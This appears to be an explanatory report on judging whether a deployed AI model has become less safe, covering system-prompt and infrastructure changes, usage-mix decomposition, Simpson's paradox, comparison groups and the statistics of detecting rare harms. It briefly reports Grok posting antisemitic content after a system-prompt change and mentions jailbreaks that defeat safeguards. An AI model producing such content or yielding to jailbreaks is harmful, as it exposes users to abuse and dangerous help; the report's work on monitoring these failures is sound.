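# What counts as evidence that a deployed AI model has become less safe

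## What "less safe" means and what else can make harm appear to rise

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are products that run on such models. Companies test a model before release, but the public uses it in ways the tests didn't cover. Companies, customers and regulators therefore also monitor it after release by collecting complaints, counting reported accidents and checking samples of live conversations for bad answers.

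Suppose that reports of harmful answers from a chatbot double in a month, and the company says the model has not changed. The company could be right. It may have changed something other than the model. Different people may have started using the chatbot, or someone may have published a way to get around its safeguards. A new reporting form may be bringing in cases that used to go uncounted. The increase may also be due to chance.

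### The parts of a deployed system

A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how input becomes output. Providers normally freeze the weights before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, in which the model learns nothing from its users until the provider trains and releases a new version. A chatbot that recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file is looking up information without changing its weights. A snapshot is one fixed, identifiable version of a model. A product name such as "ChatGPT" can refer to one snapshot this month and another the next.

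Users get answers from a deployed system, which includes the model's weights, a system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation), safety filters, tools such as web search, and settings such as how long the model reasons before it replies. It may also include routing, the step that decides which of several models gets a given question. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) announced that sensitive conversations begun on other models now went to safer ones. Someone who picked the same model as the month before could therefore get an answer from a different one.

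In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to surrounding code that was "independent of the underlying language model", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt and led the bot to mirror the tone of the posts around it, including extremist ones. On that account, the system behaved plainly worse even though its weights had not changed. The weights still matter, because an instruction can only draw out what a model is able to produce, and Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thought Grok's training had probably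 contributed too.

Ordinary product changes and bugs can also alter how a deployed model behaves. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that capped the length of answers. Customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. In 2025, three faults in the serving infrastructure had intermittently degraded Claude's answers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). These problems affected quality, not safety, but refusals to help with crimes depend on the same prompt, settings and servers, so similar problems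 could make a system less safe even when the model itself has not changed.

### Three meanings of "less safe"

People who call a system less safe may mean any of three things.

- Harm per use has risen in like conditions: the same kinds of people asking the same kinds of questions get harmful answers more often.
- Total harm has risen: more people are getting hurt, whatever the reason.
- The worst case under attack has become worse: a determined adversary can now get something more dangerous out of the system, or get it more cheaply.

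A system can become safer in one sense and less safe in another, as an invented example shows. In January, a chatbot handles 1 million conversations and gives 100 harmful answers, or one in 10,000. By June, the provider has improved it and its audience has grown fivefold with the same mix of users. It handles 5 million conversations and gives 250 harmful answers, or one in 20,000. Each user is half as likely to come to harm, but the chatbot gives two and a half times as many harmful answers in total. That same month, someone publishes a jailbreak, a wording that defeats the safeguards, and the success rate of the most effective known attack rises from 2% to 60%. The chatbot is now safer in the first sense (risk to each user), but less safe in the second (total harm) and third (resistance to attack).

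The third meaning is complicated because the model already had the weakness in January, before people knew about it. A new jailbreak shows that the provider's earlier estimate of the worst case was too optimistic, but it doesn't show whether ordinary users are worse off.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between the first two meanings to classify trends. If more people use a system while harm per use falls, the trend is "mitigating" and the paper recommends continued monitoring. If use and harm per use both rise, the trend is "escalating" and calls for urgent action. If fewer people are exposed but those who remain fare worse, the trend is "concentrating", which total counts do not reveal.

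### Numerators, denominators and base rates

A count of harmful answers becomes a rate only when it is divided by the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred. The most important rate in this report is the misbehaviour rate, which is the share of conversations or answers that a fixed measuring procedure labels as a given kind of harmful or dishonest behaviour.

Counts of reported incidents usually come without a figure for total use. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, such a count combines how much a model is used, how often its use causes harm, and how likely people are to notice and report that harm. The number of reports is roughly the product of these three factors. If each rises by 26 per cent, reports double, although no single increase looks large enough to explain it.

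The choice of denominator also affects how common a problem appears. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both figures describe what users bring to the system, and how often it answers them badly has to be measured separately.

These are base rates, meaning how often something happens in ordinary conditions, before anyone suspects a rise. When a base rate is low, a small change in the detector can greatly change the count. Suppose that 100 of a million messages (the 0.01 per cent) show real signs of psychosis or mania, and that an automatic detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one ordinary message in every thousand. It raises about 1,090 flags, of which about 1,000 are false. If an engineer then retunes it so that it wrongly flags two in a thousand, the count nearly doubles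 to about 2,090, even though the users and the chatbot behave exactly as before. OpenAI compares the problem to medical screening for rare diseases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions, its methods and its users' behaviour change.

Distribution shift is a change in the inputs a system receives. A launch in a new country or the start of the school year can change the usage mix, which is the proportions of different users, tasks and topics in the traffic. The misbehaviour rate can then change even though the system is the same.

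### Five explanations for a rise

If the system changed, the same conversation should get different answers before and after the change. The rise in harm should begin near a release date and appear only where that release applied. For example, Claude Code users complained of problems that did not affect API customers. The pattern can be harder to see when several changes overlap. Anthropic had made its three changes on different dates to different slices of traffic, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and the company's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. A rise that begins near a release date is therefore good evidence that the system changed, but a real change can also produce an irregular pattern. Attribution would be even harder if providers let model weights update during use, because there would be no fixed version to compare against.

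When the usage mix changes, the rate of harm within each kind of conversation stays flat, but the riskier kinds make up more of the traffic. Old conversations, if rerun, get the same sort of answers as before. The next section gives a short calculation that separates this effect from a change in the model. *RAW* (2026), a study of how refusals affect whether users come back, shows how much the audience alone can change a measurement. For a single pinned snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each refusal cut re-engagement by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a pool enriched with risky prompts. A reader who saw only those two numbers might well have thought they came from different models. Re-engagement is a business outcome, not a harm, and the study's figures for the smaller GPT-4o-mini were too noisy to distinguish from zero.

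When attackers have learned a new technique, the harmful conversations share a wording or structure, often come from a limited set of accounts, and start after the technique began to circulate. Ordinary users see no difference. An older snapshot of the model may fail just as badly on the new prompts, which would show that the weakness was already there. Accounts reveal more here than single messages. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* that spotting misuse afterwards is much easier than preventing it inside the model, since an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account together.

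Changes in detection or reporting can make harm appear to rise sharply. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States, received 67,000 AI-related reports in all of 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. About 380,000 of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, and Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that none of those concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had been scanning data it meant to train models on for matches with known images, and had ticked a box marked "Generative AI". Newspapers nonetheless described a flood of AI-made images. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon put its total for 2025 at 1,098,047. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts just over 7,000 reports that year, excluding Amazon's, of users generating or possessing AI-made abuse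 material.

Most of the rise came from one reporter, which was an early sign that something other than more harm might explain it. The timing of a rise can also point to another cause. Platforms' reports of child sex trafficking went from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, after a law had widened what they must report, and NCMEC attributes the increase to the law. If an automatic grader (the model or person that labels answers as harmful) has changed, evaluators can run the new grader on old conversations. If it finds more harm in them than the old grader did, the change of grader accounts for at least part of the rise. The effect of news coverage is harder to correct for. A participant in the workshops behind *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, complained that the incidents themselves are "so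 dependent on news coverage".

The remaining explanation is chance. When a rise is due to chance, the extra cases share no date, user group or wording, and the next month's figure tends to fall back. Chance matters most when counts are small. If a system normally draws four independent reports a month, about one month in twenty will bring eight or more, but a rise from 400 to 800 is far too large to be chance. Language models add some noise because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that most published measurements of changing behaviour lack the error analysis needed to tell a real change from this kind of noise.

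The five can also cause one another, so finding one explanation doesn't rule out the others. A death that makes the news prompts other families to come forward and leads curious people to test the chatbot's limits. A system prompt that makes a chatbot warmer may attract lonelier users, and a later analysis would then find a change in the usage mix that was caused by a change in the system.

### Does a change in users excuse the system?

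Suppose an investigation finds that the system hasn't changed and that harm rose because more vulnerable people now use it. People who agree on all these facts still disagree about whether the system has become less safe.

One view is that the model is not to blame when harm rises because of a shift in use. The best argument for this view rests on the limited information available to a model. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which fraudulent emails lure people to a malicious page. The email itself is ordinary, and the model has no access to the page behind the link, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all. If phishing rises because more fraudsters have signed up, retraining the model will do little, and better email scanners and link blocklists will do more. Narayanan and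 Kapoor apply the argument mainly to misuse and say it is weaker for accidents. They still want anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

OpenAI made a version of this defence in court after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* reported that OpenAI's response listed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes of his death. The company also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

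The other side says that a product is unsafe if it is unsafe for the people who now use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, such as the road layout and speed limits for a self-driving car. A car that is safe on motorways can become unsafe when its owners start driving it past schools, even if its software hasn't changed. Eight US state attorneys general made a similar argument in suits against OpenAI in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The suits also cite the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings as part of a façade of safety. No court has yet decided these allegations.

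Both camps accept that safety depends on context, but they disagree about who is responsible for that context. The answer depends largely on whether the provider could have foreseen the new users and protected them. A provider sets the age rating, chooses the markets and writes the advertising, so it partly determines the usage mix. It can hardly call teenagers unforeseeable users of an app rated 13+, but a fraudster who hides his purpose is harder to anticipate. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to *AI safety is not a model property*, sensibly argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or the setting around it, and that no general rule determines which belong where.

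A shift in users is a good reason to doubt that the system got worse, but it doesn't show that the system is good enough for the people it now serves. A provider that has shipped a bad system prompt can restore the old one. If the users have changed, restoring an old version won't help, and the provider needs age checks, different routing or a model trained for the new audience. Responsibility also shifts, sometimes to a business customer that gave children access to a general-purpose chatbot. When only the users have changed, a hospital whose contract promises safe answers for its patients has grounds for complaint, but a company whose contract promises an unchanged snapshot does not.

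## Separating a change in users from a change in the system

A chatbot's overall misbehaviour rate is an average over everything people do with it. To compute it, an analyst sorts the conversations into kinds of use, multiplies each kind's share of the traffic by the misbehaviour rate within that kind, and adds up the results:

overall rate = Σ (share × rate)

The sign Σ means "add up over all kinds of use". Suppose a chatbot has only two kinds of use. Coding makes up 90 per cent of its conversations and goes wrong once in 100,000 conversations. Personal advice makes up the other 10 per cent and goes wrong 20 times in 100,000. Coding contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and advice contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2.0, so the overall rate is 2.9 per 100,000.

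Now suppose the overall rate rises to 6.7. Personal advice may have grown from 10 to 30 per cent of the traffic while each kind of conversation goes wrong as often as before (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7). Or the mix may have stayed the same while the rate for personal advice rose from 20 to 58 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 58 = 6.7). Someone who sees only the overall rate can't tell whether the mix of users changed or the chatbot's personal advice now goes wrong almost three times as often.

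### Splitting a change into two parts

In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate the two kinds of change. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each introduced a version to economics in 1973, and the method is now called the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. It breaks down the difference between the old figure and the new one by changing one factor at a time.

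The analyst first keeps the old mix and puts in the new rates. The result is a standardised rate, the misbehaviour rate the system would show if its usage mix were held at a fixed reference mix (here, the old one). Any gap between the old overall rate and this standardised rate comes from changed behaviour within the kinds of use. The analyst then puts in the new mix as well, and whatever further change results is due to the mix. With s for shares, r for rates, 0 for before and 1 for after:

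change in overall rate = Σ s₀(r₁ − r₀) + Σ (s₁ − s₀)r₁

The first sum is the behaviour part and the second is the mix part. The table applies the formula to the example and to another case, in which coding grows to 96 per cent of traffic and both rates rise by half. All rates are per 100,000 conversations.

| Case | Coding / advice share | Coding / advice rate | Overall rate | Standardised rate | Behaviour part | Mix part |
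|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% / 10% | 1 / 20 | 2.9 | 2.9 | – | – |
| More people seek advice | 70% / 30% | 1 / 20 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 0 | +3.8 |
| Advice gets worse | 90% / 10% | 1 / 58 | 6.7 | 6.7 | +3.8 | 0 |
| Everything gets worse, fewer seek advice | 96% / 4% | 1.5 / 30 | 2.64 | 4.35 | +1.45 | −1.71 |

In the last row, the overall rate falls by 9 per cent although both kinds of conversation have become 50 per cent riskier, because the safer kind now makes up a larger share of the total. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. A provider that published only the overall rate could truthfully report an improvement even though neither kind of conversation had become safer.

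The size of each part depends on the order of the steps. If the analyst changes the mix first in that last case, the rate drops from 2.9 to 1.76, and the new behaviour then raises it to 2.64. The behaviour part is +0.88 instead of +1.45, but it is positive in both orders, so the system got worse either way. Many analysts average the two orders, which gives +1.165 for behaviour and −1.425 for the mix.

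That agreement disappears when rates move in opposite directions. Suppose an update raises the coding rate from 1 to 3 and halves the advice rate from 20 to 10. The standardised rate rises from 2.9 to 3.7 if the reference mix is 90% coding and 10% advice, but falls from 6.7 to 5.1 if the mix is 70/30. Both results are correct, so a provider that chose its mix afterwards could choose the more flattering one. The provider should therefore fix the mix in advance and publish the separate rates alongside the standardised one.

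### How fast the mix moves

Usage changes quickly enough for this to matter. In the March edition of its *Economic Index*, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal conversations on Claude.ai rose from 35 to 42 per cent of the total between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent. Student holidays and a wave of casual new users each explained part of the shift. Personal use varies even more within the week, rising from about 35 per cent on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends, according to the June edition (Anthropic, 2026).

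If personal conversations had the example's advice rate of 20 and everything else had a rate of 1, the shift between November and February would raise the overall rate by 17 per cent, from 7.65 to 8.98. The rate would also rise by about a third every weekend, so comparing a Friday with a Saturday would show an apparent decline in safety even if the model had not changed.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations recorded during its own deployment and during that of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. With the model and test set-up held fixed, switching between the two sets of conversations changed the rates of the 20 misbehaviours they tracked by a factor of about 2.5 at most. A change in what people asked was therefore enough to more than double the rate of at least one kind of misbehaviour.

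Much of this change comes from new users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot, from April to September 2024. Simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 per cent of tasks, and requests to write text rose from 6.1 to 11.6 per cent. Yet when they followed about 12,000 individual users, those users' habits hardly changed, and the overall shift occurred because later users differed from earlier ones.

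This suggests an easy check, tracking the misbehaviour rate among a fixed group of established users. If the rate rises there too, newcomers can't be the whole explanation. However, Hicke and Tomlinson measured topics, message length and whether tasks got done, not harm. The group also leaves out everyone who quit, perhaps because the answers were bad.

### What defeats the calculation

The decomposition can mislead if its categories are too broad. In the example, "personal advice" might cover both recipes and suicidal crises. Suppose everyday questions produce harmful answers in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and crises in 96. If crises make up 20 per cent of personal advice, the category's rate is 20 per 100,000. If they grow to 60 per cent, the rate is 58, the same figure that looked like proof of a worse system. An analyst who treats personal advice as one category would blame the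 update, when splitting it in two would show that only the users had changed. Finer categories help, but each contains fewer harmful answers, so chance has a larger effect on its rate.

Sorting errors can also make a change in users look like a change in the system. Language models usually do the sorting, and their labels don't always match human ones. If the sorter files one in ten advice conversations under coding, the measured coding rate at the original 90/10 mix is about 1.2 instead of 1. At 70/30, more advice conversations are misfiled and the measured rate rises to about 1.8. Coding appears to have become nearly 50 per cent more dangerous, though neither the system nor the sorter has changed.

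People who ask for the same thing can also differ in ways that task categories don't capture. Anthropic's March report compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer ones. The experienced users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points with further controls for the model, country and type of use. The company could not say whether users had learned or whether early adopters were more skilled to begin with, and these figures measure success rather than safety. Still, if an influx of beginners can lower the success rate within a task, it could plausibly raise the misbehaviour rate too.

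The "behaviour part" can therefore include the behaviour of users. A decomposition in Anthropic's June report shows this, although it compares two products instead of two dates. On a five-point scale of how much the user leaves to the AI, Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than ordinary Claude conversations. About a third of the gap came from differences in what people made, and the rest came from people handing over more of the work when they made the same kind of thing. A typical blog post took 13 rounds in chat and a single prompt in Claude Code. Part of the gap persisted when both products ran the same class of model. An analyst who attributed all of the difference within categories to the model would have misread most of the gap.

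Feedback is the hardest problem, because a change in the system may itself cause the change in users. A new model can attract different people, and it can change how existing users write their prompts. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured the second effect in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to versions of the image generator DALL-E and asked them to reproduce a target picture in at least ten attempts. People with DALL-E 3 got closer than people with DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, they got only 51 per cent of the improvement. The other 49 per cent came from people writing different prompts for the better model.

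Because the experiment assigned versions at random, the new version caused the entire improvement, including the half that came through changes in users' behavior. A standard decomposition would count much of that half as a change in inputs. The experiment measured picture quality, but the same could happen with harm. Categorizing conversations by the user's opening message reduces the problem, because the chatbot hasn't yet influenced that conversation, but doesn't remove it, because people remember how earlier conversations went.

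### What machine-learning research adds

Real conversations vary in far more ways than a table of categories can list. Machine-learning researchers have built methods that attribute a change in a model's performance to many possible shifts at once.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the factors that contributed to it. The rule averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. With two factors, it gives the same averages as before, +1.165 and −1.425 in the Simpson's paradox case. The method needs a diagram of which variables cause which, a record of every variable in it, and old data that cover every situation found in the new data.

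The diagram is a demanding requirement, but Zhang and colleagues show why it is necessary. In their simplest example, the same loss of performance arises whether X influences Y or Y influences X, but the variable responsible differs, and data alone generally can't establish the direction of influence. The same problem arises with chatbots, because users' distress may lead to worse answers or result from them.

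New uses cause another problem. If a provider adds a voice companion in June, there is no January rate for companion conversations to compare against. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing like with like only where the two periods overlap. Their main example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was 70 per cent accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61 per cent accurate in Maryland. Their method splits such a drop into three parts:

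- Maryland may have more of the people whom the model already found hard to predict in West Virginia.
- People with the same recorded characteristics may have different chances of employment in the two states.
- Maryland may have people of a sort that West Virginia's data hardly contained.

Cai and colleagues warn that factors missing from the data can produce the second of these, so even this more careful split doesn't rule out unrecorded differences as the cause.

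*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same two-part split but tests whether any sizeable subgroup has deteriorated by more than a set tolerance. The researchers applied the test to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. When the model moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1 per cent on average, but by 15.4 per cent in a subgroup that made up two fifths of the new data. The test pointed to the number of emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals' data had been extracted differently. Once they corrected this, the change in patient mix no longer produced a significant drop in any subgroup, so the apparent difference between patients was partly a difference in record-keeping.

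*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) adds a remainder for the part of a change that the chosen subgroups don't explain. In one test, a model's average predicted rate of breast cancer malignancy was 25.3 percentage points lower for later cases than for earlier ones. Across 100 ways of dividing the patients, the unexplained share of that change ranged from 0.4 to 31.2 per cent. A provider that attributes a change to its mix of users should publish the remainder and say how many sets of categories it tried before choosing one.

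All four methods explain why a model performs differently on new data, assuming that the model itself stayed the same. To study whether a deployed system has changed, an analyst can adapt them by treating the grader's verdict on each answer as the outcome to be explained. The within-category part then combines the effects of changes to the weights, system prompt, filters or grader with those of unrecorded changes in users. A large value is a good reason to investigate the system, but it isn't enough to show that the system changed.

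### Comparison groups and timing

Statistical adjustment works only on what someone recorded. A comparison group can also deal with unrecorded changes, provided that they affect both groups alike.

The best comparison is a randomized trial, which only the provider can run. If the provider gives an update to a randomly chosen half of its users, the halves differ only by chance and by the update, so a persistent gap between them comes from the update. As with DALL-E, that gap includes any change in how people word their requests. It leaves out people who sign up because they heard about the new model, since they weren't users when the halves were assigned.

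Without random assignment, users of an old snapshot that the provider still serves can act as the comparison group. Suppose the harm rate for personal advice goes from 20 to 58 on the updated system, and in the same weeks from 20 to 50 on the old snapshot. The rate rose 30 points without the update, so the update accounts for only 8 of the 38 points. This assumes that both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount had there been no update. They may not have if cautious business customers stay on the old snapshot while everyone else switches. The two versions may also share filters and servers. A fault in a shared filter would raise both rates, and an evaluator using this comparison would wrongly attribute the rise to a change in users.

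A product that did not get the update can also serve as a comparison group, as Claude's API did when Claude Code got worse in spring 2026. But use of the two products may also be diverging for reasons unrelated to the update. Between August 2025 and February 2026, according to Anthropic's March report, the share of computing and mathematical tasks rose by 14 per cent in API traffic and fell by 18 per cent on Claude.ai, as programmers moved from Claude.ai to the API. If coding is the safer use, Claude.ai's overall rate of unsafe behaviour would have risen relative to the API's even if neither system had changed. Standardising both products' rates to the same mix of tasks before comparing them removes the recorded part of this shift.

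Another check uses outcomes that the update should not affect. If a provider changes how its chatbot handles talk of self-harm, the share of opening messages that mention self-harm should stay level at first, because users write them before the chatbot answers. A jump in that share on the release date suggests that the audience changed. An equal rise in an unrelated fault, such as help with malware, also suggests this, although a broken filter could cause it too. The check works only if the update can't affect the chosen outcome and a change in users would.

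Timing can provide evidence even without a comparison group. An update arrives on a particular date, while the mix of users usually changes over weeks, so a sudden change at a release suggests that the system caused it, and a slow rise suggests that something else did. For example, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *Who's in Charge?* that a model release alone could not explain a rise spread over several months. But users can also change overnight. Tax questions to Claude were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April. A well-publicised launch also brings in curious newcomers on the same day the system changes. And a change in the system can look gradual if the provider releases the update to a few more users each day.

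A step change in the misbehaviour rate at a release also has to stand out from the rate's ordinary variation. Williams and colleagues compared how much misbehaviour rates moved during a single model's deployment with how much they moved from one model to the next. For the median category, the movement within a deployment was larger. The change of model made the bigger difference only among the categories that moved most. OpenAI had also updated system prompts during those deployments, so some of the apparent background noise may have come from changes to the system. To judge a step change at a release, an analyst therefore needs rates from many weeks in which the system did not change, and a dated log of every change to the prompt, filters and settings to identify those weeks.

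## How many events it takes to tell a rise from chance

For rare harms, the chance variation from month to month can be larger than the change an analyst is looking for.

### What zero events can show

Suppose evaluators grade 300,000 conversations and find no harmful answers of a certain kind. If the true rate is p, one conversation is free of the harm with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluators want the highest rate at which a clean result would still have a 5 per cent chance:

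(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300,000 conversations, the limit is 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the evaluators would expect three harmful answers, but would find none about one time in 20. A service with 10 million conversations a day could pass this test and still give 100 harmful answers a day.

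*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no complications from new operations. The same arithmetic makes it hard to prove that self-driving cars are safe. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock) estimated that demonstrating the cars' reliability on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of test miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on templated maths problems. Even where a model never failed, its true failure rate could have been as high as 5.3 in a million.

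The rule assumes that the grader catches every harmful answer. If it catches only half and finds none in 300,000 conversations, the true rate could still be 2 in 100,000. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

Evaluators with access to a model's internals can test more efficiently. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that periodically shifts effort towards half-written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare failure. This helps estimate how often a model fails on chosen prompts, but not how often users send such prompts.

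### Detecting a doubling

To detect a change, an analyst has to compare two counts that both vary by chance. Suppose the rate of harmful answers rises from p₁ = 1 to p₂ = 2 per 100,000 conversations, and the analyst grades n conversations from each period. The second period is expected to have n(p₂ − p₁) more harmful answers than the first. For rare, independent events, the variance of a count is about equal to its expected value, so the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation (the typical size of its chance variation) of about √(n(p₁ + p₂)).

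At the 5 per cent level, the analyst declares a change when the counts differ by more than 1.960 standard deviations, which happens by chance 5 per cent of the time. A real rise of exactly that size would pass the limit only half the time. To pass it 80 per cent of the time, which statisticians call 80 per cent power, the expected rise must be 0.842 standard deviations larger, or 2.802 in all:

n(p₂ − p₁) = 2.802 × √(n(p₁ + p₂))

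n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.85 × 0.00003 / 0.00001² ≈ 2.35 million

The analyst needs that many conversations from each period. A slightly fuller formula in *Statistical primer*, a medical guide to sample sizes, gives the same figure here.

The ability to detect a rise depends more on the number of harmful answers than on the number of conversations. Detecting a doubling takes about 24 harmful answers in the first period and 47 in the second. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 conversations, 23,500 conversations per period are enough to produce that many. Smaller rises take far more data to detect, as the table shows for a starting rate of 1 per 100,000.

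| New rate per 100,000 | Conversations needed in each period | Expected harmful answers, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 785,000 | 8 / 24 |
| 2 | 2.35 million | 24 / 47 |
| 1.5 | 7.85 million | 79 / 118 |
| 1.1 | 165 million | 1,650 / 1,810 |

If a long record has already established the old rate, only the new rate is uncertain, and about 1 million new conversations are enough to detect a doubling. This smaller sample is enough only if the old rate was steady, but live rates vary from week to week.

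### How many alarms are false

Providers usually track many kinds of harm at once. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 in the OpenAI study described earlier. If an analyst tests 20 categories whose true rates haven't changed, each at the 5 per cent level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent among the tests, so that each of the 20 uses a level of 0.25 per cent. The chance of any false alarm then stays at or below 5 per cent even if the tests are related, as they may be when they share a grader. But at the stricter level, detecting a doubling from 1 per 100,000 takes about 4.5 million conversations per period instead of 2.35 million.

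Even a single test at the 5 per cent level can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a provider ships 1,000 updates and 5 per cent of them, or 50, do harm. On average, a test with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-positive rate catches 40 of the harmful updates and also flags 47.5 of the 950 harmless ones. About 46 per cent of the 87.5 alarms are therefore real. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless updates that set off an alarm, and people often mistake it for the share of alarms that are false.

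A second test on fresh conversations confirms 32 of the 40 real alarms and only about 2.4 of the false ones, so 93 per cent of the confirmed alarms are real. However, the provider now misses 18 of the 50 harmful updates instead of 10.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

An ordinary test limits the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent for a single check planned in advance. If a dashboard repeats the test every day, each check is another chance for a false alarm. A run of bad luck in the first week can set one off even if the excess would have disappeared by the end of the month. Two evenly spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate to about 8 per cent, and ten raise it to about 19 per cent. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

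Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated an ordinary test set to a 10 per cent false-alarm rate. The actual rate quickly exceeded 10 per cent when they repeated the test as data arrived. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found a larger effect when monitoring an unchanged AI grader against human labels. An ordinary test, repeated at every new observation, gave false alarms in 75 per cent of runs on one dataset and 67 per cent on another. A test designed for continuous checking gave false alarms in 3 per cent of runs.

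Sequential tests account for repeated checking in the calculation. A Bonferroni correction for every check would also control the false-alarm rate, but it requires more data than necessary because today's check uses mostly the same conversations as yesterday's.

### A sequential test, step by step

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, compares two specific possibilities. Suppose the established rate is 1 harmful answer per 100,000 conversations and the provider wants to detect a rise to 2. The provider keeps a score, equal to the probability of the data so far if the rate is 2 divided by their probability if the rate is 1. The score starts at 1. Each harmful answer doubles it, because a harmful answer is twice as likely at the higher rate. Harmless conversations are slightly more likely at the lower rate, so they gradually reduce the score, multiplying it by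 about 0.37 over every 100,000 conversations.

For a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 80 per cent power, Wald's upper limit for the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16 and his lower limit is 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. The provider concludes that the rate has doubled if the ratio is above 16, and that it hasn't if the ratio is below 0.21. Between those limits, the provider keeps collecting data.

| Batch of 100,000 conversations | Harmful answers | Calculation | Score |
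|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 × 4 × 0.37 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 × 2 × 0.37 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.1 × 8 × 0.37 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.2 × 4 × 0.37 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.7 × 16 × 0.37 | 27.6 |

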